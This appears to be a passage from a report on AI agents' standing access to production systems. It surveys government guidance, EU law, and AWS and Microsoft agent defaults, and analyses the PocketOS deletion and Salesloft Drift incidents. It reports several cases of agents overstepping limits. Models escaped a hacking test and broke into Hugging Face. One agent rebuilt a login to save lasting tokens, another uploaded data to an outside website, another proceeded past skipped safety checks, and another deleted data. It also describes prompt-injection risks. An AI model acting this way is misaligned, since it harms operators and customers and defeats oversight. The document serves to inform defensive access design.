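A backup can restore deleted records, but it can't undo their disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Payments can sometimes be refunded, but the refund may depend on the recipient's cooperation. The effects of downtime are also permanent, since restoring a booking system on Monday does not help a customer who needed a car on Saturday. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that very few systems can undo outside effects such as payments.

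Being able to undo an agent's changes does not justify giving it broad read access. An agent that can read every customer record and contact an outside address can do permanent harm without changing anything in the company's systems.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this on recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. Requiring approval before every write would have stopped the agent at that action in 18 cases. They also tried a stricter rule, under which calls that could send information out required approval once the agent had read any data. This rule would have stopped the agent in all 29 cases, and it added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The 11 extra cases all depended on treating a web page fetch as a possible leak, which is reasonable because an agent can put stolen data in the address it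 requests. The recordings came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 29 cases were selected, so the results don't measure how many attacks the rule would stop in practice.

### Urgent repairs and interactive diagnosis

Proposed changes suit planned work, such as adding a server or adjusting a firewall, but not emergencies. A review that takes 15 hours is too slow during an outage. Even a fast pipeline is too slow for diagnosis, where each step depends on the result of the last. If every step needs a pull request and a ten-minute pipeline run, a 15-step diagnosis takes at least two and a half hours. Read-only access helps, but some diagnosis requires a change, such as restarting one server to see whether the fault persists.

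Many repairs can't be made by editing a configuration file. Restarting a stuck process or cancelling a runaway query doesn't change the desired infrastructure, so Terraform has nothing to apply. The pipeline may also depend on the systems that have failed.

The delivery pipeline may also undo repairs made directly to the system. Suppose an agent adds memory to a server during an outage without editing the configuration. By default, Terraform tries to make the server match the configuration, so its next run may remove the extra memory and bring the outage back. Whoever makes an emergency repair therefore also needs to update the configuration before the pipeline runs again.

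*POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a research system that makes repairs directly in small, reversible steps. It saves a checkpoint for each step, measures how severe the fault is to decide whether to keep the step, and has a separate agent that can undo steps already taken. This approach suits a change to a memory limit better than a command that deletes data. It also requires an agent with write access during the outage, so a team using such a system still has to decide how the agent gets that access and when it loses it.

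## What governments and standards bodies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises organisations on how an AI agent should get access and when it should lose it. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance is strict about access, but its strictest sentence is hard to reconcile with the rest.

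### What the six agencies say about access

| Part of the guidance | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. |
| Operating agents: privileges | Require just-in-time credentials for high-impact or privileged actions. Make the agent prove its identity afresh before every privileged call. Have a central policy decision point check each request. |
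| Operating agents: human approval | Prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without a person's prior approval. Designers or operators decide which actions need it, never the agent. |
| Appendix A | Replace static, long-lived secrets with ephemeral credentials that expire when the job is complete. Limit permissions to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed. |

The appendix goes furthest, listing what an organisation should have in place before it deploys any agent, including controls on permissions as well as credentials. An agent on a server with a permanently attached role meets the advice on secrets because its credentials are short-lived, but it doesn't meet the advice on timeframes if it needs the role only four times a month. The appendix also tells organisations to revoke elevated rights as soon as a sub-task ends. An organisation that followed all of this would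 come close to zero standing privilege for anything powerful, though the agencies don't use that term.

The recommendations are less clear about read-only access. An agent that monitors memory use all day has to keep reading the figures, so a standing permission to read them could satisfy the wording.

### Low-risk tasks and privileged credentials

Read literally, the introduction rules out much of the work that operations teams want agents to do, such as changing a production database or deploying a new version of a payment system, because these are not low-risk tasks. An organisation that followed it literally would never let its agents take high-impact actions, so it would have little use for the later advice on credentials for such actions.

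Distinguishing privilege from risk resolves part of the conflict. Restarting a test server requires a privileged permission, so a just-in-time credential makes sense, even though a mistake would do almost no harm. The distinction doesn't explain the agencies' advice on high-impact actions, which they say include resetting systems and deleting critical records.

The conclusion of the guidance suggests a different reading, in which organisations start with low-risk work and the credential advice applies once they move beyond it. The agencies advise organisations there to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks. Elsewhere they recommend giving agents more access and autonomy in phases, and withdrawing some of it after failures.

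The phased reading is more plausible because it gives every recommendation a purpose. It also matches what the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote on 24 July, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test of their hacking ability in which the usual safeguards had been deliberately turned off. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's systems, reached the internet, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use.

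In its July statement, the agency encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI rather than repeating the low-risk limit, and called agents a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders. It advised them to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope, and to keep human approval for high-impact actions. An agent that defends a network may have to cut off an infected server or disable an account, so it can't do much of the job without powerful permissions. The statement does not discuss how long an agent should hold those permissions.

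However, the May guidance recommends using agents "only" for low-risk tasks, and the agencies have not withdrawn that restriction. A company that lets an agent change production systems should therefore expect an auditor to ask what evidence justified going beyond it.

### What the guidance leaves open

The agencies do not define a low-risk task or say how long an ephemeral credential should last. They sensibly tell organisations to classify actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility, but two companies could classify the same service restart differently. The agencies suggest human approval for "system resets". If that includes restarts, an agent can't restart a failed service overnight unless someone is awake to approve it.

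The guidance also recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. They don't explain what to do when waiting for a person is more dangerous than acting, as it might be for a hospital whose patient records are offline.

Officials disagree about how much human involvement is practical. In a Washington discussion on 21 October 2026, reported in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued that a person must always be involved. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies with shrinking resources could manage this at every step. He preferred restricted privileges and continuous monitoring, and he would not let an agent inherit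 his own access. Rojas has the better argument for routine actions, because people review long runs of prompts badly. His argument is weaker for deletions, because monitoring may record the loss without preventing it.

The joint guidance is advice, so an organisation does not break the law simply by ignoring it. Its disclaimer says that readers should not treat it as legal advice. The guidance may still matter if a customer writes it into a contract or an investigator uses it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

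### NIST's questions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more detailed advice, and began with a draft for public comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft consists mostly of questions. The hardest is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The same difficulty leads teams to grant broad, lasting access.

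Other questions bear directly on how long access should last. Booth and colleagues ask whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or change with each task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They also ask how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds, sensibly assuming that some will.

The paper proposes building on existing standards. Besides OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, these are:

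- *OpenID Connect*, which adds proof of who has logged in to OAuth.
- *System for Cross-domain Identity Management* (SCIM), which automates creating, changing and removing accounts across systems.
- *Next Generation Access Control* (NGAC), which bases decisions on attributes of the user and the resource, and can change a policy in response to an event.

SCIM could help remove an agent's forgotten accounts, and NGAC could support a rule that permits restarts only while an alert is open. But somebody still has to write that rule, and none of these standards can determine how much access a particular repair needs.

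One of the three proposed use cases is software development and deployment, including delivery pipelines that use agents. The project leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least initially.

### What NIST has published since

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that runs the project, has released a summary of them and now accepts comments continuously (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now write in place of "AI" under an executive order of September 2026.

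NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on the responses, describes how teams give agents access. Many give them long-lived keys because this is the fastest way to get a trial working. Others run agents under a developer's own account, so an agent has all the access the developer has, and no one can tell from the records which of them did what. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more access, much as the PocketOS agent did.

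The post also describes how an agent could gain new credentials during a task. MCP lets an agent ask its user for more information, which could include a password. MCP's specification warns against requesting sensitive information this way, but if a user supplies the password anyway, the agent has access that no administrator approved.

NIST mostly recommends familiar remedies, including narrowly scoped tokens tied to their holders and sandboxes for agents on local machines. It does not treat constant human approval as a substitute, and compares the resulting fatigue to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until they accept one. NIST also refers to "least standing privilege", which leaves room for some lasting access, and admits that organisations have not put the principle into practice everywhere.

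In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations protect identity and access tokens from attackers. These address theft rather than hijacking. NIST turned to agents' access more broadly on 27 October. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) sets out principles for giving agents identities and access.

Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. What the agent is permitted to do should be separate from what it decides to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

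The word "temporary" rules out standing access more clearly than "least standing privilege" does. However, organisations are to apply the tenets according to the risk of each use, so lasting permission to read harmless measurements may still be acceptable. NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans to finish the project with a practice guide describing working systems built in its laboratory. Until then, companies have no tested NIST design to copy.

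### Preparing for an agent that exceeds its task

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, described in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but companies that deploy agents can use them too. The article calls the document the first government effort to tell designers and deployers how to reduce the risks of agents, but the joint guidance was published five months earlier.

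The practices include least-privilege access, infrastructure that is used once and discarded, and network connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway. The agencies tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their setup. This is a good reason to search an agent's machine for stray keys before starting it, rather than relying on the agent to leave them alone.

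The agencies also define an *SI control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An action that results from a prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. The PocketOS deletion seems to fit the definition, while the hypothetical theft of the online shop's backup would not, even though both agents used valid credentials. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but it matters less when designing permissions, since a narrower token limits the damage in both cases.

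Responding to an incident involving an AI agent means cutting off its access quickly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants. They pointed out that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach other services, and said credential revocation needs more work. Revocation would be especially hard for a company with several copies of a long-lived key, because it must first find out which systems accept the key.

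Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection has some merit, because practices aimed at the organisation running an agent do little for an outside company that receives the agent's calls. Such a company can protect itself by offering narrowly scoped tokens and delaying deletions, as Railway now does.

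### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list it as further reading. Two of its entries are most relevant to standing access.

OWASP's *Identity and Privilege Abuse* entry covers agents that inherit too much authority, reuse cached credentials or pass their access to other agents. Its remedies include short-lived permissions limited to a task. *Tool Misuse and Exploitation* covers agents that use legitimate tools harmfully while staying within their permissions. The Supabase database deletion belongs mainly under this entry.

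OWASP's list is a guide to what can go wrong. Like the government guidance, it has no legal force.

### Legal duties that already apply

Some binding rules on computer access in general also apply to AI agents' credentials. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 9(4)(c) requires them to limit access to what is necessary for legitimate and approved activities.

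A supplementary regulation, 2024/1774, gives most of these firms more detailed duties. Under Article 20, they must be able to identify each person and system that accesses their information. Article 21 requires least privilege. Neither article mentions AI agents, but an agent that logs into a bank's database is a system that accesses the bank's information.

Article 21 also requires firms to assign privileged and administrator access on a "need-to-use" or ad hoc basis, and to withdraw access without undue delay once it is no longer needed. Firms must update access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.

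The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) restricts standing access but doesn't prohibit it. A bank can't leave an agent with administrator rights after a project has ended, but it could argue that an agent on call every night needs continuous access. The six-month interval between access reviews also implies that some access will last for months.

The NIS2 Directive (2022/2555) covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Article 21(2)(i), which takes effect through national laws, requires access control policies. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 adds detail for cloud providers and several other kinds of digital business. Section 11 of its annex covers access by systems as well as people and requires least privilege.

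Many small software companies fall outside both laws. If they handle personal data covered by the General Data Protection Regulation, Article 32 still requires security appropriate to the risk, including the ability to restore access to the data promptly after an incident. A company whose agent can delete the only usable backup would struggle to show that it has this ability. None of these provisions sets a maximum lifetime for a credential.

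### Who is accountable

An agent can't pay compensation or answer to a regulator, so responsibility has to fall on people or companies. The six agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors in advance. This advice is useful, but it leaves each organisation to decide who is responsible.

Under Article 5(2) of the EU's DORA, a financial firm's management body bears ultimate responsibility for managing its technology risk. Article 28(1) keeps the firm responsible for meeting its obligations when it buys technology services from others, so a bank can't avoid its duties by using another company's agent. Article 20 of the EU's NIS2 directive requires management bodies to approve and oversee security measures, and allows them to be held liable for infringements.

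These rules set out who answers to the regulator, but not how to divide a loss among the company that used an agent, the agent's maker, the developer of its model and the host that accepted the token. In a dispute like the one between Crane and Railway, a court would probably need to examine the contracts and what each company had told its customers.

Good records make such disputes easier to settle. In one of the joint guidance's examples, several agents cause an error in approving payments or updating records, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which was responsible. Giving each agent its own identity and recording who delegated each task would help. Participants in the NIST workshop also called for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and incident reporting. For an agent with access to production, those terms should state who must revoke its credentials in an emergency,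 and how quickly.

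## When standing access can be defended

Official guidance strongly discourages standing access but allows limited exceptions, and operations teams have practical reasons to use them. An outage can take down the service that issues credentials. Some old systems accept only a fixed password, monitoring runs continuously, and small teams have nobody to run a credential broker. Deployment scripts have also had standing access for years.

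### Repairs during an outage

The usual argument for standing access is that an agent can make repairs at night without waiting for a person. In an example from Microsoft, memory use on a production service reaches 94% at 3:47 a.m. Azure SRE Agent finds no recent deployment, finds that a restart fixed the same problem before, and proposes another restart. In Autonomous mode it restarts the service immediately, while in Review mode it waits for someone to approve. Microsoft promotes the product partly as a way to let on-call engineers get back to sleep, but it also recommends Review mode for production incidents, which means an engineer still has to wake up to approve the restart.

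An agent can restart a service without standing access and without waking anyone if an issuer automatically grants it that right while an alert is open. But the repair then depends on the issuer and any broker being up. A broker that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for 0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. If a repair needs three such services and they fail independently, all three are up 0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time, which leaves about 130 minutes a month when the repair can't be made.

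A broker's downtime only matters when something else needs repair, so these figures sound worse than they are. If faults occur independently of the broker, about one in 1,000 will coincide with its downtime. A company with ten faults a month would have one such fault roughly every eight years.

But failures often aren't independent. A broker in the same data centre as the booking database goes down when the data centre does, and both may rely on the same network or login system. If one fault in ten also disables the broker, the same company loses its agent's help once a month, probably during its worst outages. Running the broker elsewhere reduces this risk but can't remove it, because a broker in another building still can't get credentials if the cloud platform has stopped issuing them.

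### Cached grants and sealed credentials

One reply is to renew tokens early, so that the agent still has a valid token if the issuer briefly goes down. Microsoft says Azure SRE Agent renews its tokens for services such as GitHub 20 minutes before they expire. An issuer outage shorter than that does no harm, but one of 43 minutes could leave the agent without a token.

Early renewal helps only an agent that already has a token. Under the rule that ties restarts to an open alert, the agent has no token when the outage begins, and an issuer that is down can't create one. The agent must therefore have received the permission in advance, which is standing access even if the grant is narrow and the issuer renews it every hour.

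Standing access seems acceptable for restarts. A company could let its agent restart any of five named services, each at most three times an hour. A small program on each server would enforce the limit, even when the credential issuer is down. The joint government guidance warns about stale "allow" decisions, and this design deliberately accepts one. An attacker who exploited it could repeatedly interrupt the services, which is bad but recoverable, whereas using the same design for deleting volumes would be reckless.

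Repairs that need more powerful access call for a sealed emergency credential. Administrators create it in advance, store it away from the systems that might fail, and set an alarm that goes off whenever anyone uses it. During the outage a person takes it out, makes the repair, and then replaces it. The repair therefore has to wait for a person, who may be asleep. Letting the agent retrieve the credential would avoid that wait, but it would give the agent standing access again, because the agent could also retrieve the credential when there was no emergency. Staff also need to practise the procedure, because a password that nobody has tried for two years may not work.

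An expiring token can lead an agent to acquire a lasting credential. Microsoft's engineers describe an early test in which their agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure, and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new access and refresh tokens to disk for reuse. A permanent token might have prevented this, but it would have given the agent standing access from the start. Microsoft instead moved the login code and the credentials off the machine where the agent runs its commands.

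### Old systems with fixed passwords

A warehouse program from the 1990s may accept only a username and password. Okta sells short-lived access, but even its guide *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* recommends zero standing privilege only "where feasible". Okta concedes that companies may have to change their architecture so that every system an agent touches can support short-lived credentials, and that they may have to adopt zero standing privilege in steps.

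A broker in front of the old system can keep the password and offer the agent a few fixed requests, such as looking up an item's stock. If the risk lies in the server rather than the program, the broker can do more. *AI agents are not service accounts* (Okta, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Okta's product created a temporary account on a production server for one session, then removed it. A gateway was the only network route to the server, so the agent couldn't bypass it. Getting from the analyst's browser to a working connection took 37 seconds, which is fast enough for most repairs.

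This reply is weaker for the warehouse program's own password, which stays valid indefinitely. Other programs may use the same password and could break if the team changes it. Old copies may also remain in files the agent can read. The broker must also be able to parse the program's commands to restrict them. If nobody has documented those commands in twenty years, the team may be able to safely offer only a few read-only lookups.

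### Continuous monitoring

Standing access is easy to defend for an agent that monitors memory use all day, as long as it can read only measurements. The agent needs the figures continuously, and replacing its credential every few minutes would add ways for the system to fail without reducing what the agent can see.

Logs and configuration files are different, because they can contain secrets. Microsoft's engineers describe asking their agent to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert. It had no tool for reading images, so it found a free text-recognition website and uploaded the screenshot. This was a test image, but a customer's data could have leaked the same way. In another case, the agent found a credential in a customer's repository. It repeated the credential in its report and stored it in its memory with a reminder not to use it, which created two more copies that weren't on anyone's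 list for replacing credentials.

A password found this way can also turn read access into write access. If a log contains the database administrator's password, an agent that can read the log and reach the database can delete the tables.

A team also can't rely on the model to recognise what it shouldn't read. In Okta's tests, an agent with read-only access to a server consistently declined to open the file that stores password hashes, but after a few attempts it agreed to examine a map of a program's memory, which sounded like ordinary investigative work. A policy on the server blocked the command. Okta makes the product that enforced the policy, but even a read-only agent needs a list of what it may read, whichever product enforces it.

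A company can reduce the risk further by restricting where the agent can send data and by removing secrets before text reaches the model. Microsoft is piloting this kind of removal internally. The software removes only the secrets it recognises, and the same limit applies to personal information. AWS says its DevOps Agent does not filter personal information from its summaries, and advises customers to remove this information before storing logs.

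### Small teams

According to Okta, many teams end up with standing access by putting a service account or shared API key in a configuration file and shipping the project once the agent works. This can be a sensible use of time for a company of three people. A credential broker needs updates, monitoring and someone to respond when it fails, and a neglected broker that holds every key could be worse than a single key with narrow permissions on one machine.

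Large companies haven't solved the problem either. SailPoint, which sells identity tools for agents, reports that 79% of enterprises run agents in production but only 2% have deployed such tools, according to Help Net Security's *SailPoint adds AI agent discovery, temporary access and compliance automation* (2026). A company without these tools doesn't necessarily give its agents too much access, so the 2% is better evidence of low adoption than of widespread danger.

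A small team can get much of the protection without a broker. AWS ranks shared, static keys at the lowest maturity level for agent permissions and a separate role for each agent one level up. Attaching such a role takes little work and leaves no key on disk. PocketOS could have used a project token instead of an account token and kept a backup with another company.

These measures don't remove standing access, because the role stays attached. A one-person company also has nobody else to review a change, and it can't issue narrower tokens than its host supports. But if the role reaches only one test environment and the agent can't delete the backups, the remaining risk may be smaller than the risk of running a security system badly.

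### Parity with scripts

Denying an agent a key to production can seem inconsistent if a deployment script may hold one. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's API did not distinguish between scripts and agents.

Agents and scripts that hold long-lived keys pose the same risk from theft, since a stolen key does the same harm whichever program it came from. That is a reason to take long-lived keys away from scripts as well. But the two aren't comparable for mistakes and hijacking, because a script follows a fixed path and, as AWS points out, an agent does not.

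A team can often keep the benefit by letting the agent start the deployment script. The script's key stays on the build server, and the agent chooses only which approved release to deploy. This works only if the agent can't edit the script. It also doesn't help with unfamiliar faults, where an agent is most useful, because nobody has written a script for them.

### What two commercial agents may do by default

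AWS and Microsoft both sell operations agents, and both start them with limited rights. Their defaults differ once the agent wants to change something.

AWS DevOps Agent starts with what AWS calls read-only investigation permissions. If a firewall blocks legitimate traffic, for example, the agent reads the logs, network routes and recent configuration changes, then presents a plan for review (Help Net Security, *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents*, 2026). According to an earlier edition of AWS's security documentation, the agent could open tickets and support cases but could not change any other resources, and this limit was a defence against prompt injection.

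AWS relaxed that limit on 25 August 2026. Takayama (2026) tested the new option in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The customer has to register a role for changes and then turn the feature on. AWS's ready-made policy for the role allows almost everything except managing identities, credentials and accounts. However, AWS states that the role "is not a standing grant". An operator has to approve every change, and AWS then issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation.

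Takayama broke two demonstration systems to see what the agent would repair. In one, he deleted a firewall rule that let traffic reach a database. The agent recommended restoring the rule but couldn't do it, because the operation was not on AWS's supported list. In the other, a network route was missing, and the agent restored it after he clicked Approve. AWS also does not let the agent delete resources, even with approval, and tells operators to delete them with their own credentials.

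AWS's claim about standing access is fair with respect to the model, which can't use the role without an approval. But the role stays in the customer's account, and AWS's service can use it whenever an operator gives approval. The customer is trusting AWS to write each temporary policy correctly, much as it would trust a broker. Replacing the ready-made policy with a narrower one would limit the damage if AWS made a mistake.

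Azure SRE Agent starts at the Reader level, and Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources* suggests the Privileged level only after "you trust the agent's behavior". According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, a Reader-level agent that borrows an administrator's permissions during a long investigation reuses them for every operation in that task.

| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
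|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Read-only role | Reader level, plus a lasting right to close alerts |
| Making changes | Off until the customer registers a role and enables it | Borrows an administrator's permissions, or uses its own at the Privileged level |
| Approval | Required for every change | Required in Review mode; not required in Autonomous mode if the agent has its own permission |
| Deleting resources | Refused, even with approval | Blocked |

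Microsoft sets the agent as a whole to Review mode by default, but sets new incident response plans to Autonomous. This makes little difference at the Reader level, where the agent has to ask for permissions anyway. But if a customer later raises the agent to Privileged without checking its response plans, the agent can start changing production by itself. Microsoft's engineers describe a stricter boundary for production, in which every change waits for a person.

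The default for network access is also too loose. Microsoft leaves outbound connections unrestricted unless the customer chooses otherwise, but it recommends unrestricted access only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data. A customer should restrict outbound connections before giving the agent access to production logs.

### Never, or almost never

Okta's article on service accounts takes the strictest position: "Don't issue standing credentials at all." SailPoint's technology chief says that "standing privilege is dead". Both companies sell replacements for standing access, which doesn't make them wrong, but their products show how hard the rule is to follow.

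In Okta's demonstration, the agent could get a token only because an analyst had just logged in. This helps accountability, but it doesn't work when nobody is there to log in, such as in the middle of the night. SailPoint proposes AI agents that monitor other agents and continually adjust their permissions. Such an agent would presumably need a lasting permission to change permissions, which is among the most dangerous an agent could hold.

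Microsoft has moved towards the same position. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) describes Dynamic Permissions, which give an agent authority only for an approved task and only while the task needs it. Company-wide policies also prevent the agent from getting authority that its user doesn't have.

### Only for narrow, low-impact permissions

The six agencies' joint guidance comes closest to a middle position. It limits agents to low-risk tasks and rejects broad access, but does not require every harmless permission to expire. AWS takes a similar approach with another product, its FinOps Agent, which analyses cloud spending. Once a customer sets up a scheduled automation, the agent can create tickets and add comments in the task tracker Jira without asking.

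This position addresses most of the practical arguments for standing access while preventing the worst outcomes, but it can be hard to decide what counts as low-impact. Closing an alert changes nothing in a server, but it can hide an attack on one. Posting a comment can cause harm if another agent reads it and follows an instruction planted in it. A team should therefore consider both what an operation changes and who or what will act on the result.

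### More access as the record grows

A third approach is to give an agent more freedom once it has behaved well. Microsoft, for example, advises automating whatever a team has consistently approved over two to four weeks.

Standing access is appealing because, as Microsoft's engineers explain, a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, likewise said that approving actions individually limits how useful agents can be, according to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. His colleague Marc Brooker told Mint that he prefers to keep people "on the loop", where they set limits in advance, in *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*.

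A month is a short trial, however. Suppose an agent proposes three restarts a week and all twelve in four weeks are good. Even if the faults behind them were a random sample of those the agent will face, an agent that made bad proposals 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of the same record (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a bad-proposal rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 good proposals in a row.

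The twelve also would not be a random sample of attacks. If nobody planted instructions in the logs during the trial, the record contains no evidence of how the agent responds to them. An attacker can also wait until the team removes the approval step.

Unusual faults cause the same problem without an attacker. Microsoft's engineers had told their agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it went ahead, partly because it matched the situation to an earlier one in which shutting down the machine had been safe.

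AWS's new Greenlight service, which derives rules for agents partly from their past behaviour, needs the same scrutiny. An agent may not restore any backups in a calm month, so rules based on that month could block a restore that the company urgently needs. The rules could also approve an excessive operation just because the agent had often used it.

A better trial includes failures and attacks. An article on DZone reports that an operations agent was confidently wrong when tested on simulated services with injected failures. A team could also make each safety check unavailable in turn and plant instructions in the logs, as an attacker might. Since attackers adapt, passing such a test doesn't prove that the agent is safe, but it is much better evidence than a month of ordinary restarts. The team should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, because the earlier results are for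 the old one.

A good record can justify letting an agent make more restarts without asking, because the team can tolerate an occasional bad one, but it can't justify a permission whose misuse would ruin the company. Microsoft's engineers want an independent check to score each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it, though they admit that this is the least settled part of their design.

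### Access by task

The following limits would be a reasonable starting point for a company with one production system and a person on call. Logs have their own row because they carry a much greater risk of disclosure than measurements do.

| Task | Autonomy | Duration of access | Required checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading metrics | Read only, without approval | Standing | Measurements only; no right to close alerts |
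| Reading logs and configuration | Read only, without approval | Length of the investigation | Remove known secrets; restrict outbound connections |
| Restarting a service | Act alone within fixed limits | While an alert is open, or a standing grant if the issuer may fail too | Named services; a cap on restarts; a health check afterwards |
| Changing a network rule | Act after approval | One change | Show the exact ports and addresses; confirm the target; prepare a way to reverse it |
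| Deleting data | Propose only | None for the agent | Look up the environment; test a separate backup; delay the deletion |
| Changing permissions | Propose only | None for the agent | A second person reviews; the agent can't edit the approval rules |

Standing access seems defensible for only one change in the table, restarting a service, and only if the service can safely restart at any moment. If restarting a payment system loses transactions, the restart should require approval.

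Permission changes get the strictest treatment because they can give an agent access to the actions in every other row. AWS applies the same logic in DevOps Agent, which blocks operations that hand a role to another service, since the agent could use that service to do what it can't do directly.

### What would have stopped the two incidents

The deletion at PocketOS and the theft through Salesloft Drift both involved lasting tokens, but few controls would have worked against both.

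| Control | PocketOS deletion | Salesloft Drift theft |
|---|---|---|
| Access that ends with the task | Yes, if the token had expired after the last domain change | No, because the chat agent needed access all day |
| A token limited to certain operations | Yes, but Railway offered no domain-only token | Partly, by exposing fewer kinds of record |
| A sandbox without stray credentials | Yes | No |
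| A broker that checks each request | Only if it had replaced the token in the file | Only if Salesforce had accepted requests from nowhere else |
| Approval enforced by the host | Very probably | Only if it had covered bulk queries and exports |
| Connections only from approved addresses | No, because the agent ran on the developer's machine | Yes, against an attacker connecting from elsewhere |
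| Delayed deletion and separate backups | No, but recovery would have been quick | No |
| A more careful model | Probably | No |

Several of these answers depend on where the company puts the control. An approval prompt inside Cursor might have caught the deletion, but it could still have gone through if the prompt didn't cover that command. A check in Railway's API would have applied whichever program sent the request. The 48-hour delay Railway has since added works this way, although it makes the deletion reversible rather than preventing it.

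Accepting queries only from approved addresses protected Okta, but this control has a gap too. The attacker had also got into Drift's own AWS environment, and someone who could send queries from there might have passed the check. Salesloft's customers therefore also needed narrow tokens and limits on how much data one integration could export.

Credential expiry is the most commonly recommended control, but it would have helped PocketOS far more than Salesloft's customers. Salesloft's Drift had to answer website visitors at any hour, so it was designed to have standing access. Those customers could still have limited which records Drift could read and kept passwords and cloud keys out of their support cases.
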